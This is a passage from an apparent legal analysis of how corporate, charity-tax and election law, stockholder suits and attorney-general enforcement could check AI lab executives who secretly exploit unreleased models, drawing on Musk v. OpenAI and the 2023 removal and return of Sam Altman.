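OpenAI is still private, so its directors do not get the presumption for listed companies. Some of them run businesses that buy from OpenAI, but those ties would matter under section 144 only if they gave a director a material interest in the licence or a material relationship with the executives who wanted it. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed that its three committees of independent directors existed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who would review the licence.

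Approval might not be final at OpenAI either. Section 144 allows courts to grant equitable relief when directors approve a deal in violation of the company's charter. OpenAI's charter contains the mission-only rule, which could well apply to early access to a powerful unreleased model as a safety or security issue. If the directors approved the licence because the fee was attractive, a court could cancel it even though none of them had a stake in the firm.

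Section 144 has a similar exception for deals that violate an agreement with a government authority to which the company is "a party or subject". A plaintiff might cite the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). But the Foundation signed that agreement and the PBC did not, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the PBC is subject to it.

Anthropic's directors may balance profit against the mission even on safety questions, so a plaintiff would find it harder to argue that accepting a good fee violated the company's charter.

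#### The price of exclusive access

If nobody disinterested had validly approved the licence, the executives would have to defend it as fair, which would depend largely on the price. A lab can work out what it costs to run a model for six months, but exclusive access is much harder to value. A hedge fund might pay far more than the computing cost for a model its competitors could not buy, but the lab would not know how much more unless it asked for bids.

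Even a perfect price would protect only the company and its stockholders. If the executives' firm paid exactly what the highest outside bidder would have offered, the stockholders would lose nothing, but the executives would still have a capability that nobody else could use. Company law generally treats such a sale as legitimate.

### Private inurement and excess benefit at OpenAI

The Foundation must also follow federal tax rules for charities, which bar it from letting its net earnings benefit its insiders (private inurement). Similarly, under OpenAI's founding documents, the nonprofit does not exist for "the private gain of any person", a restriction that Not For Private Gain quoted to the attorneys general.

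The traditional penalty for private inurement is the loss of the charity's tax exemption. That hurts the charity and the public it serves more than the insider who took the money. In 1996, Congress added section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, which taxes influential insiders when a charity gives them an economic benefit worth more than what they provide in return. The difference is called the excess benefit.

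#### A $100 million excess benefit

Suppose an executive on the Foundation's board secretly uses a model for six months without paying, and an outside customer would have paid $100 million for the same access. The excess benefit is $100 million, and the executive owes an initial tax of 25 percent of it. If the executive does not correct the excess benefit in time, the Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* adds a tax of 200 percent of it. Correction means undoing the benefit as far as possible, usually by repaying its value with interest.

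| | Executive corrects in time | Executive does not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tax (25 percent) | $25 million | $25 million |
| Additional tax (200 percent) | None | $200 million |
| Repayment | $100 million plus interest | None |
| Total cost | $125 million plus interest | $225 million |

These taxes go to the federal government, so only the repayment compensates the organization for what the executive took. The executive could not avoid liability by later calling the access part of their pay, because a benefit counts as pay only if the organization clearly treated it as pay when providing it.

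The tax depends on the value of the access, not on what the executive earned with it. If the executive refused to correct and their firm made $1 billion by trading with the model, they would pay $225 million in tax and still be $775 million ahead, unless a court ordered the return of the profits. The tax is therefore a weaker deterrent than company law for very large gains.

Foundation directors who knowingly approved the benefit would owe a tax of 10 percent of it, but Congress has capped this tax at $20,000 per transaction. Staying silent can count as approval if a director knew the facts and had a duty to speak. A $20,000 tax is unlikely to do much to deter directors of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

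#### Who owes the tax

The tax falls on "disqualified persons", meaning people who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years. Voting members of its board automatically qualify. Sam Altman is on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its *2024 Form 990* lists him as principal officer. A company in which disqualified persons hold more than 35 percent of the voting power also counts, so an investment firm they own could owe the tax too.

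The rule is less certain to cover other OpenAI executives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, whether it does depends on all the facts. Having founded the charity or running a substantial part of its activities suggests influence. A senior researcher who controls access to the best model but has no role at the Foundation might fall outside the rule.

#### Benefits that come through the PBC

The models belong to OpenAI's business, so the tax applies only if the rules treat a benefit from the PBC as a benefit from the Foundation. They do if the Foundation controls the PBC, which for a company with shares means owning more than half of its stock "by vote or value".

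The Foundation's 26 percent stake at the recapitalization was well short of half the PBC's value. The argument that it controls the PBC by vote is much stronger, because its Class N shares let it appoint every PBC director, and tax law usually measures voting power by who elects the board. An executive contesting the tax could point out that ordinary shareholders also have votes, including the power to remove some directors. The tax probably covers benefits given through the PBC, but OpenAI's unusual share structure leaves room for dispute.

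If the Foundation did not control the PBC for tax purposes, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could argue that the PBC was an intermediary, meaning a third party that receives something from a charity and passes the benefit on to an insider. That argument would fit poorly if the PBC had built the model itself.

#### Approval in advance

For licensed use, the tax rules offer a protection similar to section 144's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2019), the IRS presumes that a price for the right to use property is fair if people without a conflict of interest gathered data on comparable prices, approved the price in advance and recorded their reasons at the time. If the Foundation controls the PBC, the PBC's own board or committee could give that approval.

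The IRS can rebut the presumption with evidence that the price was too low. Approvers would also struggle to find comparable prices for a model the lab had never offered to anyone else. They could ask outside firms to bid, but that would reveal that the model existed.

#### Whether private-foundation rules apply

The name "OpenAI Foundation" suggests a private foundation, a type of charity usually funded by one family or company. Private foundations face stricter rules than other charities. Most dealings with their insiders are illegal even at a fair price, so licensed use would be much harder to defend. A private foundation and its insiders together also generally cannot hold more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock, according to IRS guidance reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

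OpenAI's nonprofit does not appear to be a private foundation. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* also describes it as one. Section 4958 is therefore the relevant rule, and a fairly priced licence can be lawful.

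These charity rules don't apply to Anthropic, because it has no nonprofit parent. An Anthropic founder who took $100 million worth of access would not owe this tax, though they could owe the company a great deal.

### Political use and the labs' missions

Insiders can breach the duty of loyalty for reasons other than money, so political use could be a breach even if it produced no profit. Section 144 defines a material interest to include any "actual or potential benefit" that the company's stockholders do not generally share, if it would probably affect a director's judgment. A law that made a chief executive harder to remove could be such a benefit. Delaware courts also treat it as bad faith for an officer to act deliberately for a purpose other than the company's interests.

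That purpose is hard to prove. Large companies lobby all the time, and their executives usually have authority to direct that lobbying. A bill that burdened competing labs might help the stockholders as well as the executives.

A breach would be easier to prove if the executives had hidden the project from the board, worked for a candidate whom the company had not decided to support, or drafted provisions that helped them personally but did nothing for the company. Records of their instructions to the model could be the best evidence, if the lab had kept them.

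Section 4958 might also apply if OpenAI insiders had used the model for personal political ends. The excess benefit would be the market value of the access, which could be far smaller than the value of the political power it helped them gain. Using the model for genuine company lobbying would create no excess benefit to tax.

Election law could provide a clearer answer than the duty of loyalty. Federal law prohibits corporations from contributing to federal candidates, and letting a candidate use a valuable model for free to plan a campaign could count as a contribution. But corporations may spend on politics independently of candidates, and they may lobby for new laws. The Foundation cannot support or oppose candidates because it is a charity, but that ban does not automatically cover a taxable company it controls.

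#### OpenAI's mission-only rule

The mission-only rule limits what OpenAI's directors may consider but does not directly restrict executives. A secret political project would therefore not violate the rule until the PBC's board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had a decision to make about it. Directors who then let the project continue because it was good for business would violate the rule, but only if the project raised a safety or security issue.

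There are two arguments that the mission-only rule would cover the executives' use of the model. First, under the California memorandum, all decisions by SSC members acting in that role are safety and security matters, so the rule would apply to the committee's decision if it took up the executives' use. Second, the committee oversees model "development and deployment", and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers models deployed inside the company. Using an unreleased model to plan election campaigns could count as internal deployment.

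However, the committee's job is to oversee safety and security practices, and an election plan may involve no technical failure. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) described the aim as keeping the PBC's financial interests from diluting the safety mission, which is a different problem from a chief executive who wants political power.

Even if the rule applied, the executives could argue that their plan served the mission, and the directors would have to decide whether it did. The OpenAI Charter's commitment to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power would be strong evidence against the executives. But directors who trusted them might accept that the concentration was not "undue".

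#### Anthropic's stated benefit

Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, does not explicitly ban political use and mainly gives the board discretion. Anthropic says its legal form gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects along with profit. If informed directors with nothing to gain decided that a political project served humanity, a court would probably defer to them. Founders on the board would have a weaker claim to deference if the project strengthened their own position.

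A plaintiff therefore has somewhat more basis for a claim under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's. Neither lab's purpose clearly prohibits political use by people who say, and may believe, that they are serving that purpose.

### What a court could undo

A court that finds a breach can choose among several remedies:

- **Disgorgement** means that the insider hands over the gains. In *MobilActive* (2013), the Court of Chancery weakened the common defence that the company could not have developed the opportunity itself, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Corporate Opportunity Doctrine*. Executives could not safely keep trading profits on the ground that the lab had no trading business.
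- **A constructive trust** treats property in the insider's hands as belonging to the company. It is how Loft got the Pepsi shares. If executives had used a lab's model to build a competing one, the lab could ask for ownership of the new model or the company that held it.
- **An injunction** orders someone to do something or to stop. A court could order executives to stop using a model, delete copies and preserve records.
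- **Removal** ends the insider's authority. The board can dismiss an executive, and the Foundation or Anthropic's trust can remove directors whom it chose. After a judgment that a director has been disloyal, the Court of Chancery can also remove that director at the company's request, if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. This could matter at Anthropic, where the trust cannot remove the Amodeis from the board.

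Proving a breach does not guarantee an effective remedy. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed an order cancelling Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla and awarded only nominal damages, even though the lower court's finding of breach survived, according to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025). The firm represented the shareholder. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026) notes that the court focused on whether full cancellation was a proper remedy and did not address several other issues.

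Musk could argue that he had earned his pay package through years of work. Executives who secretly used a model would have a much weaker claim to keep what they had gained. The practical problem would be returning everyone to where they were before, which would get harder the more things the executives had used the model for.

Money is the easiest gain to recover, if the lab can trace it. Knowledge is harder to recover. If the executives had used a model to find flaws in other companies' software, a court could order them to delete their notes, but they would still know the flaws. If they had used the lab's model to build a new AI system, a court could give that system to the lab by imposing a constructive trust, but by then the executives might have released it or sold copies abroad.

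A court would find it even harder to take away political power that executives had gained by using the model, because the lab never owned that power. A court hearing a claim for disloyalty could make the executives pay for the computing time and bar them from using the model again, but it could not repeal a law they had helped pass or remove a politician they had helped elect. In the coups that Tom Davidson and his co-authors describe, the executives might also control the officials who enforce court orders.

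An early injunction would avoid many of these problems. Delaware's Court of Chancery can issue one within days if a plaintiff shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. To prevent the gain, the plaintiff would need to learn of the private use, have the right to sue, and reach the court before the executives had finished using the model.

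## Who can take insiders to court, and what Musk v. OpenAI decided

A court can order insiders to stop using a model only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, asks it to. Members of the public almost never have standing to enforce a charity's mission or a PBC's stated benefit. At OpenAI, two attorneys general, the Foundation's own directors and some stockholders could bring claims. No charity controls Anthropic, so the plaintiffs there would mostly be stockholders. Elon Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, brought a claim about its mission that reached a jury in May 2026, but he lost because he had sued too late.

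### Why attorneys general enforce charities

If the trustee of a family trust takes the money, the family can sue. But a charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing group, such as a hospital's future patients or, in OpenAI's case, all of humanity. No single beneficiary can speak for the others, and few would want to pay for a lawsuit. The California Supreme Court's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) explains that attorneys general took on the job of enforcing charities' duties as representatives of the public, a practice that goes back to the early common law.

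California has since put this role into statute. *Government Code section 12598* gives the state's attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. *Section 12588* lets him make people testify under oath and hand over documents to show whether a charity is serving its purposes. *Section 12591* requires him to be a party to any case in which a court changes or ends a charitable trust. A donor and a charity's insiders therefore could not settle a lawsuit by asking a judge to drop the charity's restrictions unless the attorney general was a party to the case.

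The court in *Holt* thought that enforcement by the attorney general alone was not enough, because he may never hear about a breach and his other duties may lead him to sue only when the harm to the public is serious. The college in *Holt* trained osteopaths, physicians who emphasize the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of its 26 trustees took steps to turn it into an ordinary medical school, and three other trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided not to act because he thought it would not harm the public interest. He also argued that nobody else could sue.

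The court ruled against him on both points. It called his public-interest test "clearly incorrect", because a charity must use its assets for the purposes it received them for, even if another use would also benefit the public. It allowed the three trustees to sue because trustees are few, have a duty to manage the charity, and are in the best position to learn about a breach.

The same distinction would matter in a dispute over political use. An attorney general who saw no public harm in the executives' election plans would still have to ask whether the planning served OpenAI's mission.

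*Holt* also helps somewhat when a mission is vague. The majority trustees pointed to a clause in the college's articles that covered every branch of learning about health. The court replied that the college's main purpose was still osteopathy if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including that it had raised money on that basis for years. A plaintiff could similarly use OpenAI's early statements to donors and the public to narrow the meaning of "benefits all of humanity", although that purpose is much broader than a college's.

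### Directors, donors and people the attorney general authorizes

California later wrote down who else can sue. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the following can bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust alongside the attorney general:

- the charity itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer of the charity;
- a director of the charity;
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back in certain circumstances);
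- anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator status", which is permission to bring the case.

Plaintiffs in the first four groups must notify the attorney general, who can join the case. Donors are not listed as a group. A donor who gave under a contract that restricts the gift could qualify, but one who gave without conditions probably could not. A former employee with evidence of misuse would need relator status, which the attorney general can refuse.

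Directors have the strongest position of these private plaintiffs. In 2017 Debra Turner, a director of a charitable foundation in San Diego, sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. The four then re-elected one another and left her off the board. Lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director, but the Supreme Court of California held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that she could continue. Without this rule, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by removing the director who brought it.

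The court in *Turner* also said that a director can sue over another director's self-dealing, as long as the attorney general is a party. It said a director can ask a court to remove a fellow director for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority.

At OpenAI, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would be the directors most likely to use rights like these, because they sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. Under the rule in *Turner*, the other nine directors could vote them off the board without ending a lawsuit they had already filed. But *Holt* and *Turner* both concerned California charities, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so a court might look to Delaware law to decide which directors can sue.

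The claim would also have to concern the charity's property or powers. Since the PBC owns the models, Kolter or Christiano would probably have to argue that their colleagues had failed to use the Foundation's control over the PBC.

Under Section 5142, a court can cancel a contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the case, cancellation is fair, and no signatory paid in good faith without knowing about the charitable restriction. An investment firm owned by OpenAI's executives could hardly claim not to know about OpenAI's mission. But if that firm had resold its access to an outside company, the outside company might have a good defence.

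### Musk's claims and the refused injunction

Musk sued in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 5, 2024. He accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He claimed that he had given money for a nonprofit that would develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit, and that OpenAI's leaders had then moved its technology and staff into a for-profit company in exchange for a stake in that company.

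The hardest question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, as Fortune (2025) explained. People can give to a charity without attaching any condition beyond its general purposes, so to win, Musk needed to show that he and OpenAI's founders had agreed on something more specific.

In December 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked OpenAI's planned conversion until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in early March 2025. According to Courthouse News, she noted that Musk had a series of emails but no contract or gift document setting out terms. She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments, but found the emails too weak to meet the high standard for an injunction. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her conclusion that whether a trust existed was "a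 toss-up".

She also offered Musk a faster trial, because an unlawful conversion could harm the public interest. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, told NBC Bay Area that he took her to mean there "might well be a charitable trust", but that she needed more evidence (*Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*, 2025).

In April 2025 the judge set the trial for March 16, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025). By the time it started, six weeks after that date, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, agreed terms with the attorneys general and completed the recapitalization. Even on this faster schedule, the verdict came more than 21 months after Musk sued. The executives in the earlier example, who have a model to themselves for six months, would have finished with it long before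 then.

### How the case reached trial

OpenAI tried to end the case early, first by asking the judge to dismiss it and later by moving for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025), a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. In both motions, the defendants argued that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for claiming breach of charitable trust.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains why the judge refused both times. Because Musk sued in August 2024, his claims generally had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI pointed out that he stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The judge treated this as a factual dispute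 and left it to the jury.

### The evidence at trial

The trial opened on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk testified first. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying that he had given OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", which it used to build an $800 billion company. (Reports on the 2025 injunction ruling had put his donations at about $45 million.)

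The best evidence for a trust dates from 2015. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes text messages in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical and he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyers argued that this exchange placed a condition on his gifts. OpenAI's lawyers said it was too general to create a trust.

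Musk's lawyers also tried to show that insiders had profited. Brockman had a $30 billion stake in the for-profit. Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Cerebras and the fusion company Helion Energy, which had signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. The lawyers questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which he called creating a for-profit company without Musk "morally bankrupt". They also used Altman's removal in November 2023 to challenge his honesty.

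Altman and Brockman countered that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and then tried to merge it into Tesla. Trial evidence showed that the founders disagreed in 2017 over whether he would have "unilateral control" of a for-profit arm. He left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent. The defendants argued that he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. They also argued that OpenAI had spent his donations long before the deadline, and that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion.

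Most of this evidence concerned equity, money and broken promises. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. Musk did object to the nonprofit's transfer of intellectual property to the for-profit, but his complaint was that the wrong organization owned OpenAI's technology, not that insiders had used it for themselves.

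### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they took less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but OPB reported that she accepted it the same day. She dismissed from the bench the claims against OpenAI, its two founders and Microsoft, and told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the court's decision that the claims "are dismissed as untimely".

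Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). No ruling has been made public yet, and appeals there often take a year or more. Musk may find it hard to win because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said that whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury.

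### What the court did not decide

The jurors stopped after the questions about timing. The court therefore did not decide:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
- whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI breached one;
- whether they had unjustly enriched themselves;
- whether Microsoft had knowingly helped;
- whether Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, should have barred him from winning.

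The court also never decided what Musk could have recovered. He wanted OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure and make a payment to a charitable trust. News reports put the payment at $134 billion or $150 billion. C. Paul Wazzan, an expert witness for Musk, had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations. He had been testifying about this for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

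Wazzan's method matters for capability capture because it would have linked an early gift to the value of technology OpenAI developed much later. If a court accepted such a link, a plaintiff could argue that charitable restrictions extend to models OpenAI trained with investors' money. Otherwise, the restrictions might cover little more than the original donations, which OpenAI has already spent. Either side can still make its argument in a later case.

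### Two readings of the verdict

Musk says he lost on a "calendar technicality" and the result sets a precedent for looting charities. His lawyer, Steven Molo, believes Musk would have won if the jury had reached the question of breach. On this view, insiders who move slowly benefit from the three-year limit. A nonprofit's leaders can set up a subsidiary one year, bring in an investor a few years later and take their own shares after that. A donor may be unable to show harm at the first step, and by the time the harm is clear, it may be too late to sue.

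William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, said that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He said Musk had known the facts for years and held back his claims so he could use them against a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers also maintained that Musk's gifts came without conditions. The judge had some sympathy with the argument about competition. Outside the jury's hearing, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company while complaining about the risks of OpenAI's.

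OpenAI's reading is stronger on timing. OpenAI created its for-profit arm openly, and Musk knew the people involved. A deadline also protects charities from donors who raise old grievances when it suits them. But Savitt also said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". The jurors made no finding about what OpenAI had promised, so the verdict supports neither that claim nor Molo's prediction that Musk would have won.

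Musk's concern about precedent is also too broad. A decision about when one donor should have sued does not make the conduct lawful or shorten the attorney general's much longer deadline.

### Time limits and concealment

California's *Government Code section 12596* gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue a charity, its directors and its officers over a charitable trust. The period starts when the claim accrues, usually when he could first have sued. He has the same ten years to sue anyone who aided or abetted certain breaches, which could include a researcher with no role at the Foundation who helped its directors misuse its property.

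If the clock starts in the year of the event, the two limits compare as follows:

| Event | Three-year limit ends | Attorney general's ten-year limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI creates its for-profit arm (2019) | 2022 | 2029 |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion (2023) | 2026 | 2033 |
| Executives secretly use a model (hypothetical, 2027) | 2030 | 2037 |

When Musk lost, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still had about three years to bring a claim over the events of 2019, because California law gives him ten years to sue. He may not want to, since he promised in 2025 not to object to the recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general would have to rely on her own state's rules.

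Concealment can give private plaintiffs more time to sue. In California, the time limit often starts only when the plaintiff discovered the wrong or had good reason to suspect it. Musk argued that he did not know about the breach until Microsoft's investment, but the jury was not persuaded. Someone suing over a model that executives had used in secret would have a much better argument, because no public announcement would have alerted them. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which usually applies a three-year limit to claims of disloyalty, makes a similar allowance for hidden wrongdoing.

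The attorney general needs this help less. Section 12596 does not mention concealment. If a court counted his ten years from the conduct, he could sue until 2037 over secret use in 2027, even if he learned of it only in 2035. If the court counted from discovery, he would have longer. The insiders might reply that he could have found out earlier by using his power to demand documents, but they would first have to explain why they had hidden the conduct from him.

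Plaintiffs get the least extra time to sue over licensed use, because when executives disclose a contract to the board, the time limit starts to run for anyone who learns about it. Political use could fall anywhere in between, because colleagues might know that executives were using a model for policy work without knowing that the work was meant to keep those executives in power.

### Stockholder suits at Anthropic and OpenAI

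Stockholders can sue insiders on the company's behalf through a derivative suit. Any money recovered normally goes to the company. Delaware sets different conditions for different types of complaint.

If executives have taken company property, a stockholder can sue them for ordinary disloyalty and may need only one share to do so. The stockholder must have owned the share when the misconduct took place and must generally keep it during the lawsuit. A person who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could not bring a derivative suit over private use of a model if that use had ended in October.

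The stockholder must also first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Anthropic had six directors in late October 2026, so a plaintiff would have needed to show this for three of them. If the claim was against a founder, Dario and Daniela Amodei would be the two obvious choices. The third would have to be Yasmin Razavi or one of the directors elected by the trust, none of whom is a founder. If the plaintiff could not show that three directors lacked impartiality, the board would normally decide whether the company sued.

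Under section 367 of Delaware's PBC statute, plaintiffs can sue directors for failing to balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only $2 million of stock if that is less than 2 percent. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets* points to these suits as the way to enforce the balancing duty, though the safe harbour described earlier would still protect most informed and disinterested directors.

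Anthropic's listing made it far easier to reach this minimum. Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 2026. At that price:

$2,000,000 ÷ $88.91 ≈ 22,495 shares

About 22,500 shares would therefore have been enough to sue. Before the listing, a plaintiff needed 2 percent of the company, roughly what each co-founder owned. Two percent was about 240 million shares, which would have been worth around $21 billion at the November 20 price. The listing cut the minimum holding by a factor of about 10,000.

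Plaintiffs can also combine their shares, so 225 people with 100 shares each would qualify. Section 367 counts shares rather than votes, so the Class N stock held by Amazon and Google appears to count too. Both companies were already well above 2 percent, but they sell computing power to Anthropic and might not want to sue it.

Employees may be the most important new group of possible plaintiffs. Some probably own $2 million of stock, and they are more likely than outside investors to know who is using an unreleased model. An employee who learned that directors had approved political use of a model could now bring a balancing claim without persuading a large investor to join. But the employee would risk their career on a claim that the safe harbour makes hard to win, and any money recovered would go to the company.

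OpenAI Group PBC is not listed, so the 2 percent minimum still applies. Law360 put OpenAI's value at around $852 billion in May 2026, so a 2 percent holding would be worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but most other stockholders would have to join together to reach the minimum. Goldman's report suggests the verdict might help OpenAI go public. If it goes public, the $2 million test will apply to it as well.

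The minimum holding may not apply to every claim about OpenAI's mission. Section 367 covers directors' duty to balance interests, but OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. A stockholder could argue that breaking this rule breaches the company's charter, and that a suit over it requires no minimum holding. No court is known to have ruled on this.

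### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

These stockholder suits would not be against the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who owe their duties under a separate trust agreement. If trustees knew that a founder was misusing a model and did nothing, the company could sue them for failing to use their powers for the trust's purpose. The large, long-standing groups of stockholders that Morley and colleagues describe could also sue them for this.

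The trust agreement sets the required percentage and holding period. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* noted that the company's charter does not include them. Section 367's $2 million test does not apply to these claims, so the listing may have done little to widen the group that can bring them. People who bought their first shares in November 2026 have owned them for only a few weeks. Amazon and Google are more likely to qualify because they have invested for years and own much more of the company.

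Anthropic's board would probably have to approve any lawsuit by the company against the trustees. Directors elected by the trustees might hesitate to vote for one, since the trustees could try to replace them. The founders could support a lawsuit more safely, because the trustees cannot remove them from the board, but they would have no reason to if the complaint was that the trustees had been too lenient with a founder.

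Delaware law governs the trust agreement. The trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, partly to keep disputes in that state. A Delaware court could decide whether the trustees had ignored their duty, but it would probably be reluctant to tell them which directors to elect or remove.

The trustees might also be able to sue insiders. The trust owns one Class T share, which makes it an Anthropic stockholder. One share can be enough to bring an ordinary derivative suit, so the trust could try to sue an executive who had taken company property. The executive would probably object that a stockholder with no economic interest cannot fairly represent the other stockholders. The trustees could avoid that argument by persuading the board to sue, or by replacing directors who refused.

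## Whether overseers would find out and act in time

Musk's lawsuit took more than 21 months to reach a verdict. Directors and trustees can remove people within days, but only if they know what has happened and are prepared to act. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. It had full legal power to do so, but agreed within five days to take him back.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

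In 2023 the nonprofit fully controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on its board. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The crisis went as follows:

- On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard only shortly before the public did.
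- Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to reinstate Altman. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company.
- On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
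- Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Investors could not outvote the directors, but they stood to lose a great deal if the staff left, and some looked into suing. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering everyone a job. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees could have continued much of their work there. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

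In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review that its new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. As Stokel-Walker notes, the reviewers attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also criticized the directors for moving quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

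### How the directors learned what they knew

Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about the weeks before the firing. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said the outside directors had asked him to write a memo about Altman's conduct, which ran to 52 pages. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. The 2026 trial did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

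The directors therefore relied on two senior insiders who chose to speak to them. The company's regular reporting had been less useful. In a podcast interview in 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. The journalist Keach Hagey has reported that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

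### Two lessons from 2023

Some people conclude from the crisis that nonprofit control failed. The directors gave in because their legal control was of little use without staff, and most of the staff wanted Altman back. No court or investor had taken away the directors' powers. On this view, better preparation might have delayed the outcome but would not have changed it, since the employees would still have had valuable shares to protect and a job offer from Microsoft.

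The other lesson is that the board had a valid power and used it badly. It gave employees no examples of Altman's dishonesty. Bloomberg reported at the time that even Shear was prepared to leave unless the directors explained their reasons to him in writing. The directors had Sutskever's memo and could have used it to win over senior staff or Microsoft before announcing Altman's removal. WilmerHale's criticisms support this reading, although the firm was working for the board that replaced them and OpenAI published only a summary.

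Both explanations are probably partly right, but they call for different remedies. If the board's mistake was poor preparation, a future board could collect computer records, arrange for an interim chief executive and brief key employees before acting. But these steps take time, and each makes a leak more likely. Executives who heard that directors were looking into their private use of a model could delete the records or copy the model. The 2023 directors moved fast partly because they feared a similar counterattack.

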